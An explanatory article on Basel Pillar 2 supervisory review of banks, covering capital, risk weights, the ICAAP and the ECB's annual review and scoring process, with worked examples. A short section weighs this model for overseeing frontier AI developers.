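# Basel Pillar 2: supervisory review of banks' own risk assessments, and its use as a model for overseeing AI developers

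## Bank capital and the four principles of supervisory review

Under Pillar 2 of the international Basel rules for banks, each bank assesses its own risks and a public supervisor checks the assessment. A supervisor who finds the assessment too optimistic, or the bank badly run, can order changes. The supervisor can also demand extra capital, meaning that more of the bank's funding must come from its owners and less from people it has to repay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of central banks and bank regulators, writes the rules. They take legal effect only when jurisdictions such as the European Union and the United States write them into their own law, sometimes with changes.

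### How capital absorbs a loss

A bank runs mostly on borrowed money. In *Reviewing the Pillar 2 requirement methodology*, Buch (2025), chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, puts deposits at 64% of the funding of large euro-area banks, bonds at 17% and capital at 7%. Derivatives and other liabilities make up the rest. A bank must repay its deposits and bonds in full even if its own borrowers default. Capital is the bank's assets minus its debts, and consists mainly of money shareholders paid in and profits the bank kept.

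A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million of loans and bonds, $930 million of debts and $70 million of capital. Some of its borrowers go bankrupt, and the bank recovers nothing from them.

| $ million | Before any loss | After losing 30 | After losing 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 970 | 920 |
| Deposits and other debts | 930 | 930 | 930 |
| Capital | 70 | 40 | −10 |

The debts stay the same in every column, so the whole loss comes out of capital. A $30 million loss weakens the bank, but it can still pay everyone it owes. An $80 million loss makes it insolvent. Even if it sold everything at book value, it would be $10 million short of what it owes depositors and other creditors.

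Capital is a source of funding, and the bank has lent out the $70 million along with the rest of its funds. Bankers talk of "holding" capital or "setting it aside", but Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, warn against thinking of it as cash in a vault. Capital is useful because shareholders can't demand their money back while the bank is in business, so the bank can write down their stake without defaulting on anyone.

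Capital is also meant to absorb losses beyond those a bank expects. Farag and colleagues imagine a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them not to repay. If it charges slightly more than 5% interest, the 95 who repay bring back the full £100. The interest covers the expected losses, and capital covers the additional losses in a year when, say, 15 people default.

One reason governments regulate bank capital is that the public may have to cover a bank's losses. *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of the US Congress, describes a safety net in which the state insures deposits, the central bank lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere, and governments have added emergency help in past crises. With this protection, the owners of the example bank might well prefer to run it on $20 million of capital. They would keep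 the profits of good years, and depositors would have little reason to object because the state insures them. A capital requirement makes the owners bear more of the loss before the public does.

### Risk-weighted assets and the 8% minimum

A requirement needs something to measure capital against. Total assets would be the obvious choice, but a loan to a construction firm is riskier than a government bond, and a rule that treated them alike would nudge banks towards the construction firm, which pays more interest. The Basel rules therefore multiply each asset by a percentage, its risk weight, and add up the results. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets. With risk weights from the US version of the rules, the example bank's sum looks like this:

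| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Claims on other US banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Loans to companies | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 620 |

Its capital ratio is 70 ÷ 620, or 11.3%.

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum for that ratio at 8%. For the example bank, 8% of $620 million is $49.6 million, so it has about $20 million to spare. Part of the 8% must be high-quality capital. Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits, must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. CET1 plus a second layer, Additional Tier 1, must be at least 6%. Tier 2 can make up the rest. *Definition of capital in Basel III* (2019), from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) of the Bank for International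 Settlements, explains that the layers differ in when they take losses. CET1 absorbs losses at once. Additional Tier 1, which includes some perpetual bonds that can convert into shares, also absorbs losses while the bank is running. Tier 2 takes losses when the bank fails, before depositors do. The example bank's $70 million is all CET1, so it counts towards all three minimums.

If the $30 million loss falls instead on the loans to companies, capital drops to $40 million, risk-weighted assets to $590 million, and the ratio to 6.8%. The bank is still solvent but in breach of the rules. A loss of a little over $22 million would take it below 8%. The minimum is deliberately set above the point of insolvency so that there is time to act before a bank reaches it.

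Supervisors usually state changes in these ratios in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. For the example bank, 50 basis points of risk-weighted assets is $3.1 million.

### What the formula leaves out

The Basel Committee divided its rules into three pillars in June 2004, and the 8% minimum belongs to Pillar 1. The *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists the pillars as minimum capital requirements, supervisory review of a bank's capital adequacy and internal assessment, and public disclosure, which lets investors put pressure on a bank. Pillar 1 covers credit risk (borrowers fail to repay), market risk (traded investments lose value) and operational risk (for instance, fraud or a failed computer system).

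A bank can lose money in many ways outside that list. Suppose the example bank's $400 million of mortgages pay a fixed 4%, or $16 million a year, and the deposits that fund them cost 2%, or $8 million. If interest rates rise and the bank has to pay depositors 5%, the deposits cost $20 million, and the bank loses $4 million a year on the mortgages even if every borrower pays on time. Pillar 1 requires $16 million of capital against those mortgages both before and after the rise. The government bonds have a 0% weight because the US government is very likely to pay, but fixed-rate bonds also lose market value when rates rise.

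This is interest rate risk in the banking book, the ordinary loans and deposits that a bank keeps rather than trades. Every bank has some. The Basel Committee's *Interest rate risk in the banking book* leaves it to Pillar 2 because of its "heterogeneous nature". How much a bank stands to lose depends on how quickly its depositors move their money and how many of its borrowers repay early, and both are hard to capture in a single formula for all banks. Supervisors must still publish the criteria they use to identify banks with unusually large exposures, and where they find excessive risk or poor management, they must require the bank to reduce the risk, raise capital or do both.

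The formula also leaves out concentration of lending, but for a different reason. Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* to credit risk, a bank multiplies each exposure by its weight and adds up the results, so the total doesn't reflect whether the loans are likely to go bad together. Two banks with the balance sheet above could each lend their $400 million to 400 companies, one across 20 industries and the other in a single town that depends on a shipyard. Both would have $620 million of risk-weighted assets. If the shipyard closed and a fifth of the town's companies defaulted with nothing to recover, the second bank would lose $80 million and become insolvent.

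Buch adds that Pillar 1 covers poor risk controls and weak business models only partly or not at all. A bank where traders can exceed their limits without anyone noticing may report the same capital ratio as a bank where they can't. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory review process* also mentions factors outside the bank, such as the business cycle.

The weights can be wrong even for the risks they do cover. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks bought highly rated mortgage securities before 2008 partly because these paid more than other assets with the same risk weight, and the losses were far larger than anyone had expected. Regulators also use a backstop, the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. This protects against mistaken weights but doesn't address the risk from the shipyard.

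The Basel Committee divides uncertainties between two pillars. Pillar 1 includes a margin for those that affect banks as a whole, on the assumption that a bank is diversified and has good controls. Pillar 2 covers those specific to one bank. A single minimum high enough to cover the worst case would make well-run banks hold capital against risks they do not have.

### The four principles

The Basel Committee's *Four key principles*, a chapter of the Basel rulebook with the code SRP20, sets out how Pillar 2 should work. In plain words:

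1. A bank should have a process for working out how much capital its own risks call for, and a strategy for keeping its capital at that level.
2. Supervisors should review the bank's assessment and its ability to comply with the capital ratios, and should act if the result does not satisfy them.
3. Supervisors should expect banks to operate above the minimum ratios, and should have the power to make them do so.
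4. Supervisors should step in early, before capital falls below what the bank's risks require, and should demand a quick repair if it does fall.

FSI's *Pillar 2 framework* (2019) points out that the first principle is aimed at banks and the other three at supervisors. This matters most for the third, which tells supervisors what to expect of banks and what powers supervisors need, although it sounds like an instruction to banks. An individual bank has to hold more capital only once its supervisor or its country's law requires it.

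Principle 1 makes the bank's own management responsible for the first assessment of how much capital the bank needs. Management must be able to show that its capital targets are well founded and fit the bank's risks, and it must test them against bad but plausible events. This is called the internal capital adequacy assessment process, or ICAAP. It makes sense to start with management because nobody knows the loan book better than the people who built it. But management's assessment isn't enough on its own, because capital is expensive (shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do) and the bank therefore has an incentive to conclude that it needs little.

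Under principle 2, supervisors review the bank's assessment. They may inspect the bank on site, study its reports from their own offices, question its managers and draw on the work of its auditors. The Committee wants them to concentrate on the quality of risk management and controls, and warns them against running the bank themselves. Supervisors should also check how far the bank actually uses the risk measures in its assessment, for example to set limits or to judge how well a business line is doing. The Committee evidently saw that a bank could produce an excellent document for its supervisor and then make its decisions on some other basis.

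The Committee gives several practical reasons for principle 3. Capital ratios fluctuate in normal business. Raising new capital quickly is costly, especially in bad markets. Falling below the legal minimum is serious and can oblige the supervisor to act. Pillar 1 also leaves out some risks. An add-on is the extra capital that a supervisor asks of one bank because of that bank's risks. Suppose the supervisor of the shipyard bank sets an add-on of 150 basis points. The required ratio rises from 8% to 9.5%, and the required capital from $49.6 million to $58.9 million. The bank has $70 million and still complies, but a loss of about $12 million would now put it in breach, down from about $22 million. Its managers now have a reason to lend outside the town or to find more shareholders.

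Under Principle 4, supervisors can watch the bank more closely, restrict its dividends, make it draw up a plan to restore its capital, or have it raise money immediately. The United States ties some of these steps to fixed thresholds. With a ratio of 6.8%, the example bank would count as undercapitalised there, so it could not pay dividends and would have 45 days to submit a restoration plan. Banks can't easily dispute fixed thresholds, but the thresholds trigger action only when the ratio falls, and the shipyard bank's ratio looks healthy until the yard closes. Under the Basel principle, supervisors should use their judgement before that point.

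Requiring more capital is only one of a supervisor's remedies, and the Committee says that capital is no substitute for fixing fundamentally inadequate controls. Where better systems will take time to build, the supervisor can require extra capital in the meantime and remove the requirement once the improvements have proved effective.

### From banks to AI developers

Some researchers want governments to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, in a similar way. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision as broad powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it, and traces both to the oversight of banks. He concedes that supervisors may become too deferential to the firms they watch, or use their discretion arbitrarily. The developer's safety framework (its policy on which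 dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) and its safety cases (evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) would take the place of a bank's self-assessment.

The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* compares AI with nuclear power and finance, and finds the comparison with finance more illuminating. It describes how supervisors such as the US Federal Reserve generally look first at how a firm manages its risks, then investigate further on important questions or when the firm's information seems inadequate. It concedes that finance has widely agreed measures of risk, while AI has no consensus on how to measure a model's safety. The essay treats this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. But a supervisor without agreed measures may also end up checking whether a document is complete, because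 that is something it can check. There is also no obvious equivalent of the capital add-on. An AI developer has shareholders' money but no capital buffer scaled to the harm its models might do, so a supervisor who disbelieved its safety case would have no capital ratio to raise.

Supervisory review is disputed even in banking. In the spring of 2023 US regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, all of which were supervised. They were three of the four largest US bank failures by nominal assets. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) starts from those failures, and the question in its title matters even more to anyone who wants to copy the model. Could regulators review AI developers' own safety assessments the way supervisors review banks', or has the process at banks mostly produced documents?

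## The bank's own assessment of how much capital it needs

Banks first calculated how much capital their risks required so that they could compare one part of the business with another. Much later, supervisors began asking for the same calculations for the harder task of judging whether a bank as a whole has enough capital. The result was the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP).

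### Where the ICAAP came from

The chapter *Economic capital* traces the idea to Bankers Trust, an American bank, in the 1970s. Guill (2016), in *Bankers Trust and the Birth of Modern Risk Management*, also traces many of today's risk management methods to the bank. To compare divisions that took very different risks, the bank's managers divided each division's expected return by the capital its risks tied up. They called this ratio risk-adjusted return on capital, or RAROC. Parker (1991), in *Bankers Trust, Capital Management and Allocation*, describes how the bank used RAROC to allocate its capital to divisions and then to individual assets.

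Suppose two divisions each earn $3 million a year, and the bank's model assigns $20 million of capital to mortgage lending and $40 million to trading. Their risk-adjusted returns on capital (RAROCs) are then 15% and 7.5%. If the model is wrong and both divisions need twice as much capital, mortgage lending still earns twice as much per dollar of capital as trading, so the bank can still compare them correctly. But a bank that adds the two figures to decide how much capital it needs will arrive at $60 million when it should have $120 million. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* (2009) points out that banks built the models to rank risks and later relied on them for the total.

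In the 1990s supervisors considered using banks' credit risk models for regulation. A Federal Reserve task force studied the idea and found significant difficulties in building the models, getting data for them and validating them (Federal Reserve, 1998). It concluded that regulators could make only limited use of the models in the near term.

British supervisors had a cruder answer to the problem that one minimum doesn't suit every bank. They set each bank its own ratio, above the international 8%. Each bank had a target ratio and a lower trigger ratio, at which the supervisor would step in. This allowed for differences between banks, but the supervisor made the judgement, and the bank didn't have to produce its own analysis.

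The Federal Reserve was worried about securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans together and sells claims on them to investors. The rules of the time required the same amount of capital for most loans, however risky. A bank with $50 million of safe company loans and $50 million of risky ones needed $8 million of capital. If it sold the safe loans and lent the proceeds to other risky borrowers, its risky lending doubled but it still needed only $8 million. Richard Spillenkothen, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, wrote in *Assessing Capital Adequacy in Relation to Risk at Large Banking Organizations* (SR 99-18, 1999), a letter to examiners, that simple ratios were no longer enough for many large banks. He told examiners to check whether a bank measured all its material risks, related its capital to them, set explicit capital goals and monitored whether it met those goals.

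Most large banks didn't yet do this. They relied heavily on what regulators and markets expected and on what their competitors did, and even those with risk models generally didn't use them in decisions about capital. Spillenkothen therefore gave most banks time to improve, but expected those active in complex securitisation to have a sound process immediately.

In June 1999, a few weeks before the letter, the Basel Committee had proposed in a consultation to replace its 1988 accord with rules built on three pillars. The 1988 accord had only a few broad risk weights, which left it open to the kind of manoeuvre that worried the Federal Reserve. The final rules, Basel II, came out in 2004. According to the Committee's *Overview of Pillar 2 supervisory review practices and approaches* (2019), one of Basel II's fundamental aims was to reinforce the minimum requirements with banks' own assessments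 and supervisors' review of them. Basel II thus turned a practice that individual countries had developed into an international standard. The Committee copied parts of SR 99-18 almost word for word, including the test of whether a bank uses its risk measures to set limits and judge business lines. Spillenkothen had added that examiners should be sceptical of any measurement system that was not integral to how a bank managed its risks.

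Practice varied between countries despite the common standard. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that people in some euro-area countries saw the ICAAP as the core of a bank's risk management, while people in others saw it as a report for the supervisor. The ECB (2018) published the final version of its first ICAAP guide that November. The guide isn't legally binding, but the ECB uses it to assess the banks it supervises.

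### From a list of risks to a figure for each

The Basel Committee names five features of a rigorous process: oversight by the board and senior management, a sound capital assessment, a comprehensive assessment of risks, monitoring and reporting, and a review of internal controls. The bank starts by listing its risks.

In the current edition of its guide, published in July, the ECB (2026) asks banks to draw up this list at least once a year and to update it when, for example, they launch a new product. The bank decides which risks are material and how to classify them, and the ECB does not want it simply to copy the regulator's categories. The bank should also list each risk before taking account of any protection against it. A bank that has bought derivatives to protect its fixed-rate mortgages against rising interest rates should still list interest rate risk, because the protection may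 be incomplete and the firm that sold the derivatives may fail. For every material risk, the bank must either allocate capital or write down why it has not.

Next the bank measures each risk. Large banks tend to use economic capital, which is usually the amount needed to absorb unexpected losses over one year at a chosen level of confidence:

economic capital = loss quantile − expected loss

The quantile is the level that the bank expects its losses not to exceed with a given probability, often 99.9%. Interest and provisions should already cover the expected loss.

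If a bank makes 100 loans of £1, each with a 5% chance of default, and recovers nothing from defaulters, its expected loss is £5. If the borrowers default independently of each other, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution, and there is a 99.9% chance that it will be 13 or fewer. Economic capital is therefore £13 − £5 = £8.

A recession hurts many borrowers at once, though, so their defaults are not independent. Suppose one year in ten is a recession, and each borrower has a 14% chance of default in a recession year and a 4% chance in other years. The average is still 5%, so the expected loss is still £5. But the 99.9% quantile rises to £23 and economic capital to £18, more than twice as much as before, even though each loan is no riskier on its own.

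The bank also chooses the confidence level. Many banks derive it from the credit rating they want, since a rating implies a rough probability of failure. In a 2007 industry survey that the Basel Committee cites, banks aiming for an AA rating associated it with annual failure probabilities from 0.02% to 0.07%, which correspond to confidence levels from 99.98% down to 99.93%.

Such a figure is very hard to check. A 99.9% quantile describes a year that should come about once in a thousand, and a bank has perhaps a few decades of usable data. The Committee found in 2009 that validation of these models was at a very preliminary stage. Validation could show whether a model responded sensibly to changes in risk, but was much weaker at confirming the size of extreme losses. The ECB asks for models to be validated regularly by people who didn't develop them, and doesn't want banks to use methods they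 don't fully understand.

Economic capital models are not compulsory. Some smaller banks start from their Pillar 1 requirement and adjust it for what the formula leaves out. Even a simple adjustment involves choices, such as how to measure concentration. *Pillar 2 and Beyond* (2020), a Toronto Centre guide for supervisors, describes a common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the square of each borrower's share of lending. If all the loans are the same size, the two banks that each lend $400 million to 400 companies both score 0.0025, which is very low. If the calculation groups borrowers by the industry they depend on, the bank that spreads its loans evenly over 20 industries scores 0.05 and the bank in the shipyard town scores 1, the maximum. The Toronto Centre recommends combining several measures because a bank can have many small borrowers who all depend on the same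 thing.

### Adding the risks up

Suppose a smaller bank has $8 million of capital. Its models estimate that it needs $6 million for credit risk, $2 million for interest rate risk and $1 million for operational risk. Adding these gives $9 million, which is $1 million more than the bank has. Its managers might object that the three worst cases are unlikely to happen in the same year, so the bank needs less. How much less depends on the correlations between the risks. A correlation of 1 means two risks always rise and fall in proportion, and a correlation of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

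The usual method treats the capital figures like standard deviations. With the same correlation *r* between every pair of risks, the total is

√(6² + 2² + 1² + 2*r*(6×2 + 6×1 + 2×1)) = √(41 + 40*r*)

| Correlation between every pair | Total capital needed ($ million) | Saving compared with simple addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 13% |
| 0.75 | 8.4 | 6% |
| 1 | 9.0 | none |

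The bank has enough capital at a correlation of 0.5 but not at 0.75. The difference between the top row and the third is $1.3 million, which is more than the figure for operational risk. Leaving operational risk out would lower the bank's total by only about $0.4 million to $0.8 million at any correlation from 0.25 to 0.75.

Ideally, a bank estimates the correlations from its own history of losses. According to the Basel Committee, banks very often lack the data and rely instead on the judgement of their own risk officers or on industry averages from consultants. Many round the correlations up as a precaution, for instance to multiples of 25 percentage points. This is sensible, but a 25-point step is as large as the gap between two rows of the table.

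In the 2007 survey, more than 60% of banks used correlations in this way, and most reported savings of between 10% and 30%. Academic estimates cited by the Committee range from about 10% to over 40%. Fewer than 20% of banks used simulation methods, which model how common causes such as a recession affect all of a bank's risks together. The Committee considers full simulation potentially the most accurate method but also the most demanding, and warns that it can give a false sense of accuracy.

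The figures also have to cover the same period before a bank can combine them. Banks often measure market risk over ten days and credit risk over a year. Many convert the ten-day figure to a yearly one by multiplying it by the square root of the number of ten-day periods in a year. With 250 trading days there are 25 such periods, so a ten-day figure of $1 million becomes $5 million. This works if losses in one period are independent of losses in the next. In a long crisis, losses in one period may well be followed by more in the next, and the converted figure is then too low.

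Adding together the capital needed for each risk can give too low a total, even though it seems cautious. For example, a bank might lend dollars to companies whose income is in pesos. If the peso falls, their debts grow in pesos and more of them default. If the bank measures credit risk assuming a steady exchange rate, and currency risk assuming borrowers keep paying, neither estimate includes the extra losses that occur when the peso's fall causes defaults, so their sum doesn't either.

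In 2009, many supervisors were sceptical of banks' estimated savings and refused to accept them for supervisory purposes. European supervisors still disregard savings between risk types as a matter of principle, and the ECB asks banks to report the figures before and after the deduction. In the example, the ECB would look at the $9 million. Disregarding the savings is a reasonable defence against optimistic assumptions about correlations, but it does not correct the errors in the three figures.

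### Stress tests, the capital plan and the board's signature

A model fed with data from calm years will make risks look small, so the bank also runs stress tests, which work out what severe but plausible events would do to its capital. The ECB usually expects several scenarios, and expects them to target the bank's own weak points. The bank should consider at least every quarter whether the scenarios are still appropriate.

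At least once a year, the bank should also run a reverse stress test, which starts from failure and works backwards to what could cause it. For the shipyard bank, with $70 million of capital, failure might mean a capital ratio below 8%. If each of its 400 companies owes $1 million and the bank recovers nothing from defaulters, 23 defaults would push the ratio below that level. The bank then has to identify what could make 23 borrowers fail together, and the obvious candidate in this town is trouble at the shipyard.

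The results go into a capital plan covering at least three years, with one scenario the bank expects and others for bad times. The plan shows how profits, losses, dividends and new lending would change the bank's capital, and what management would do if it ran short. In 2009 the Basel Committee noted that banks did not seem to allow for obstacles to these actions, such as legal limits or damage to their reputation. The ECB asks banks to assess whether each action would be feasible in the scenario that calls for it. It also warns against counting the same action twice. A bank that plans to sell a subsidiary when its capital first runs low can't also list that sale in its recovery plan, which is for more serious trouble.

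Most banks want to keep their capital some way above the legal requirements, and they call the margin a management buffer. The ECB does not require this buffer, which reflects the bank's own view of how much capital it needs to keep its business model going. The ECB (2026) announced in June that it would clarify its guidance on management buffers.

Finally, the board approves the main elements of the assessment, including the list of risks, the methods and the important assumptions. Each year it signs a short statement on whether the bank has enough capital and why. Signing makes the directors answerable for choices, such as the correlation in the table, that they might otherwise leave to technical staff. The ECB expects the directors to receive updated results at least quarterly. It also expects the bank to use those results when it sets limits, plans its strategy and decides on bonuses,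 though banks vary in how far they do this.

### Two perspectives on the same bank

The ECB wants banks to assess their capital from two perspectives. Under the first, which it calls the normative perspective, the bank uses its capital plan to show whether it will meet its legal ratios over the next several years. In a bad scenario the bank may use up some of the buffers above its requirements, but it should aim to meet the Pillar 1 minimum and its binding add-on throughout.

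Under the economic perspective, the bank assesses whether its losses, as it values them itself, would exhaust its capital. Economic capital is part of this perspective. The bank looks at its position today, usually with a one-year horizon, and ignores accounting rules that let it record a loss later.

In an ECB example, a bank would lose €100 million of economic value if interest rates rose by two percentage points. From the economic perspective, the bank counts the whole loss at once. In its capital plan, the same rise lowers annual profit by €15 million at first, then by €13 million and then by €10 million. Only €38 million of the loss therefore appears within three years, and the rest comes later.

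The two perspectives also differ in what counts as capital. Tier 2 counts towards the legal ratios, but it absorbs losses only when the bank fails. Since the ICAAP is meant to keep the bank going, the ECB expects banks to leave Tier 2 out of the economic calculation. It also expects them to deduct losses that the accounts don't yet show, such as a fall in the market value of bonds that the bank carries at their original price. When a bank's credit rating falls, the market value of its debts falls too, so a calculation based purely on market values would show the bank's net worth rising as it came closer to failure. The ECB calls it imprudent to count that gain as capital.

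Either perspective can be the stricter one. A bank can comply with its legal ratios for three years while its long-term loans lose value. It can also have plenty of economic value and still break a legal ratio because of the timing of its losses. The ECB therefore asks banks to check each perspective against the other. For example, a bank's capital plan might include a stock market crash and show a heavy loss, while its economic model, built on data from quiet markets, shows a small one. The bank should then correct the model, allocate extra capital or cover the risk some other way.

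### How an ICAAP differs from a regulatory model and a supervisor's stress test

Banks use models for several purposes, and the results can look alike. The differences are mostly about who decides.

| | ICAAP | Regulatory capital model | Supervisor's stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method? | The bank | The bank, within set rules and with the supervisor's permission | The supervisor |
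| Which risks does it cover? | All those the bank considers material | The Pillar 1 risks for which the bank has permission | Those that the supervisor's scenario would trigger |
| What comes out? | The bank's view of the capital it needs | Figures for calculating the legal minimum | An estimate of the capital left after a crisis |

A regulatory capital model replaces some of the standard risk weights in Pillar 1. The ECB has to approve such models for the banks it supervises directly, as A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank publishes final first chapter of its guide* explains. Because the result changes the legal minimum, the rules constrain the model. For example, the Basel formula for credit risk fixes the correlations between borrowers, whereas in an economic capital model the bank chooses them. A bank needs no such approval for its ICAAP. The ECB also doesn't treat the Pillar 1 figure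 as a floor for the bank's own figure, but asks the bank to explain the main reasons for any difference.

In a supervisor's stress test, the supervisor writes the scenario. Many banks face the same one, which makes them easier to compare, and a bank can't choose a crisis it is well placed to survive. But a scenario for a whole country is unlikely to include a local event such as the closure of one shipyard. IFLR's *PRIMER*, an introduction to Pillar 2, contrasts the European and British approach with that of the United States, where a supervisor-led exercise is central for the largest banks. The Toronto Centre advises supervisors to compare the ICAAP with their own stress tests and risk assessments. The ECB also uses the ICAAP when it decides a bank's add-on, although in 2026 it changed how it uses the figures.

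### Risks that are "not easily measurable"

The Basel Committee asks for less precision on risks that are hard to quantify than on credit or market risk. Examples are reputational risk (a scandal drives customers away) and strategic risk (the bank bets on the wrong line of business). The bank should still include every material risk in its assessment and have a process for estimating it, but for these risks the Committee mainly expects banks to keep developing ways to manage them. In its 2009 review, the Committee suggested covering hard-to-quantify risks with stress tests, scenario analysis or similar controls. It found no best practice among banks for reputational and strategic risk, because data are scarce and the risks are difficult to model.

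The ECB is more demanding and does not let a bank leave out a risk because it is hard to quantify or because the data are missing. The bank should settle on a sufficiently conservative figure, using expert judgement if necessary, and the less certain the method, the more conservative the figure should be.

Suppose the example bank, which has $930 million of deposits and other debts, wants a capital figure for reputational risk. Its experts think that a scandal could drive away $100 million to $400 million of deposits, and that replacing them would cost an extra two percentage points of interest. The extra interest would be $2 million to $8 million a year, and the cautious choice is $8 million. The bank's records can't confirm that figure, and a supervisor who thinks it should be $15 million has no better evidence. The exercise may still be worthwhile, because it makes the bank work out which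 depositors might leave and how it would replace their money. But the bank would learn just as much without turning the answer into a capital figure.

Banks manage some risks mainly by means other than extra capital. For liquidity risk, the danger of running out of cash, they typically allocate no capital and rely on internal controls and plans for emergency funding. Having more shareholders' money does little to help a bank repay depositors tomorrow if it has already lent that money out for 20 years.

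## How the European Central Bank reviews and scores a bank

In the euro area, the largest banks send their ICAAPs to the Single Supervisory Mechanism, which consists of the ECB and the national bank supervisors. It began work in November 2014. The ECB directly supervises the banks it classes as significant, mostly those with more than €30 billion of assets. National authorities supervise the smaller banks under the ECB's oversight.

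Each significant bank goes through the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP) every year. Supervisors judge whether the bank is viable over the next 12 months and whether its business is sustainable beyond that. They then score the bank, and the ECB tells it what it must do.

A hypothetical bank has €100 billion of assets, €35 billion of risk-weighted assets and €7 billion of capital, so its capital ratio is 20%, close to the euro-area average. Much of its lending goes to companies in a coastal region that depends on shipbuilding.

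### The team and its evidence

A joint supervisory team, with members from the ECB and the national authorities, monitors the bank all year. The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) lists the evidence the team uses. Some of it comes from reports on loans, losses and capital, which every bank files in the same format. For the 2025 review, teams worked mainly with figures from the end of 2024.

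The team also reads the bank's internal documents, including the ICAAP, reports on whether traders and lenders kept within their limits, memos to the board, internal audits and whistle-blower reports. It gets other information from supervisors' stress tests, credit ratings, analysts' reports and the news. Inspectors visit the bank and report what they find, and other ECB staff compare many banks on a single subject.

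Comparing a bank with similar banks is often the quickest way to find a weak point. Suppose the bank's peers have set aside money to cover losses on 3% of their loans to shipbuilders, and this bank has done so for only 1%. It may have better borrowers, or it may be slow to admit that some of them are in trouble. The team can ask the bank about the difference and send inspectors to read the loan files.

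The ICAAP is therefore one of many sources. If an inspector finds out-of-date valuations in a bank's files, the bank has to explain them even if its ICAAP is reassuring.

### Four elements and eight grades

The team assesses four elements.

| Element | What the team assesses | A question for the shipbuilding bank |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | Whether the bank can earn enough, now and in future | What would it live on if the region declined? |
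| Governance and risk management | Whether the board and the control staff do their jobs | Does the board know how much the bank has lent to firms that depend on the yards? |
| Risks to capital | Credit, market, operational and interest rate risk, the ICAAP, and whether capital is adequate | How many borrowers would default if a yard closed? |
| Risks to liquidity and funding | Whether the bank could keep paying its debts as they fall due | Would laid-off workers all draw on their savings at once? |

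For liquidity, each bank writes a companion to the ICAAP, the internal liquidity adequacy assessment process or ILAAP, and the team evaluates that too.

The work has three phases. First, the team gathers data and decides which risks are large enough to matter. Software then compares a few indicators with fixed thresholds and produces a score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). Finally, the team examines the bank in depth and can raise or lower the automatic score within a set range if it records its reasons. The ECB calls this adjustment constrained judgement.

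Suppose almost all the shipbuilding bank's borrowers are paying on time, and its automatic score for credit risk is 2. The team then learns that the largest yard has lost its main customer. Few borrowers have missed a payment yet, so the indicators haven't changed, but the team can raise the score to 3. The automatic score gives every team the same starting point, which limits how much their scores for similar banks can differ. The software calculates it from regulatory reports rather than internal figures, because the reports are comparable across banks. An optimistic ICAAP therefore can't improve the automatic score, though it may influence the team's judgement afterwards.

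Software plays a smaller part when the team assesses how well a bank controls its risks, and there is no automatic score for controls. Under the governance element, supervisors first check whether the bank complies with a selection of requirements. If it doesn't, they ask why, whether it has broken the law and whether anything makes up for the failure. They then look at how its controls work in practice. The assessment of controls is the part of the process that carries over most easily to other industries, but it is also the part where the ECB relies most on judgement.

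Supervisors give each element its own score of 1, 2+, 2, 2−, 3+, 3, 3− or 4. They then combine the four scores into an overall score. Oprica and Bobeică (2026) find in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements* that supervisors adjust the weights of the components, which smooths changes in the overall score.

The scores summarise supervisors' opinions. They don't estimate the probability that a bank will default, and the ECB warns against reading them as credit ratings. A bank with a worse score generally has to hold more capital, and the outcome of the review also affects how often and how thoroughly supervisors examine it the following year.

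### The draft, the reply and the decision

The calendar in the ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) runs from early summer to autumn. Between mid-June and mid-July, the team discusses its draft conclusions with the bank's management. The ECB sends a draft decision by the end of July, and the bank has four weeks to comment on it under its right to be heard.

The shipbuilding bank might reply that the yard has signed a new customer, or that the government guarantees a third of the loans. The team can check these facts, and they might well change the outcome. The bank would find it harder to argue that the team has been too pessimistic about shipbuilding, since neither side can prove what will happen to the industry.

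The ECB's Supervisory Board, which includes the national supervisors, prepares the final decision. The decision takes effect unless the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, objects. It must state the facts and legal reasons behind it. Banks receive it by the end of October, and it applies from the following year. A bank that still disagrees can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to review the decision, or can challenge it in the EU's courts.

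Since 2020 the ECB has published each bank's binding capital add-on, but it keeps individual scores confidential, so investors can't see most of the reasons for the add-on.

### Capital, liquidity and orders to fix something

A SREP decision can contain capital requirements, liquidity requirements and qualitative measures. The capital part is the binding Pillar 2 Requirement (P2R), which depends on the scores. The bank also receives the non-binding Pillar 2 Guidance (P2G), which depends on a stress test.

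A liquidity requirement might make the shipbuilding bank keep more cash and easily sold bonds, in case local depositors all need their money at once. The ECB rarely sets such requirements. In the 2025 cycle, it imposed five quantitative liquidity measures on four banks, according to *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025).

Through a qualitative measure, the ECB tells a bank to fix a problem. It issued such measures to 100 banks in 2025. Of these measures, 40% concerned credit risk, 17% governance, 11% capital adequacy and 10% operational risk. Banks had to improve how they monitored borrowers, change the composition of their boards, prepare better for computer failures or improve the stress tests in their ICAAPs.

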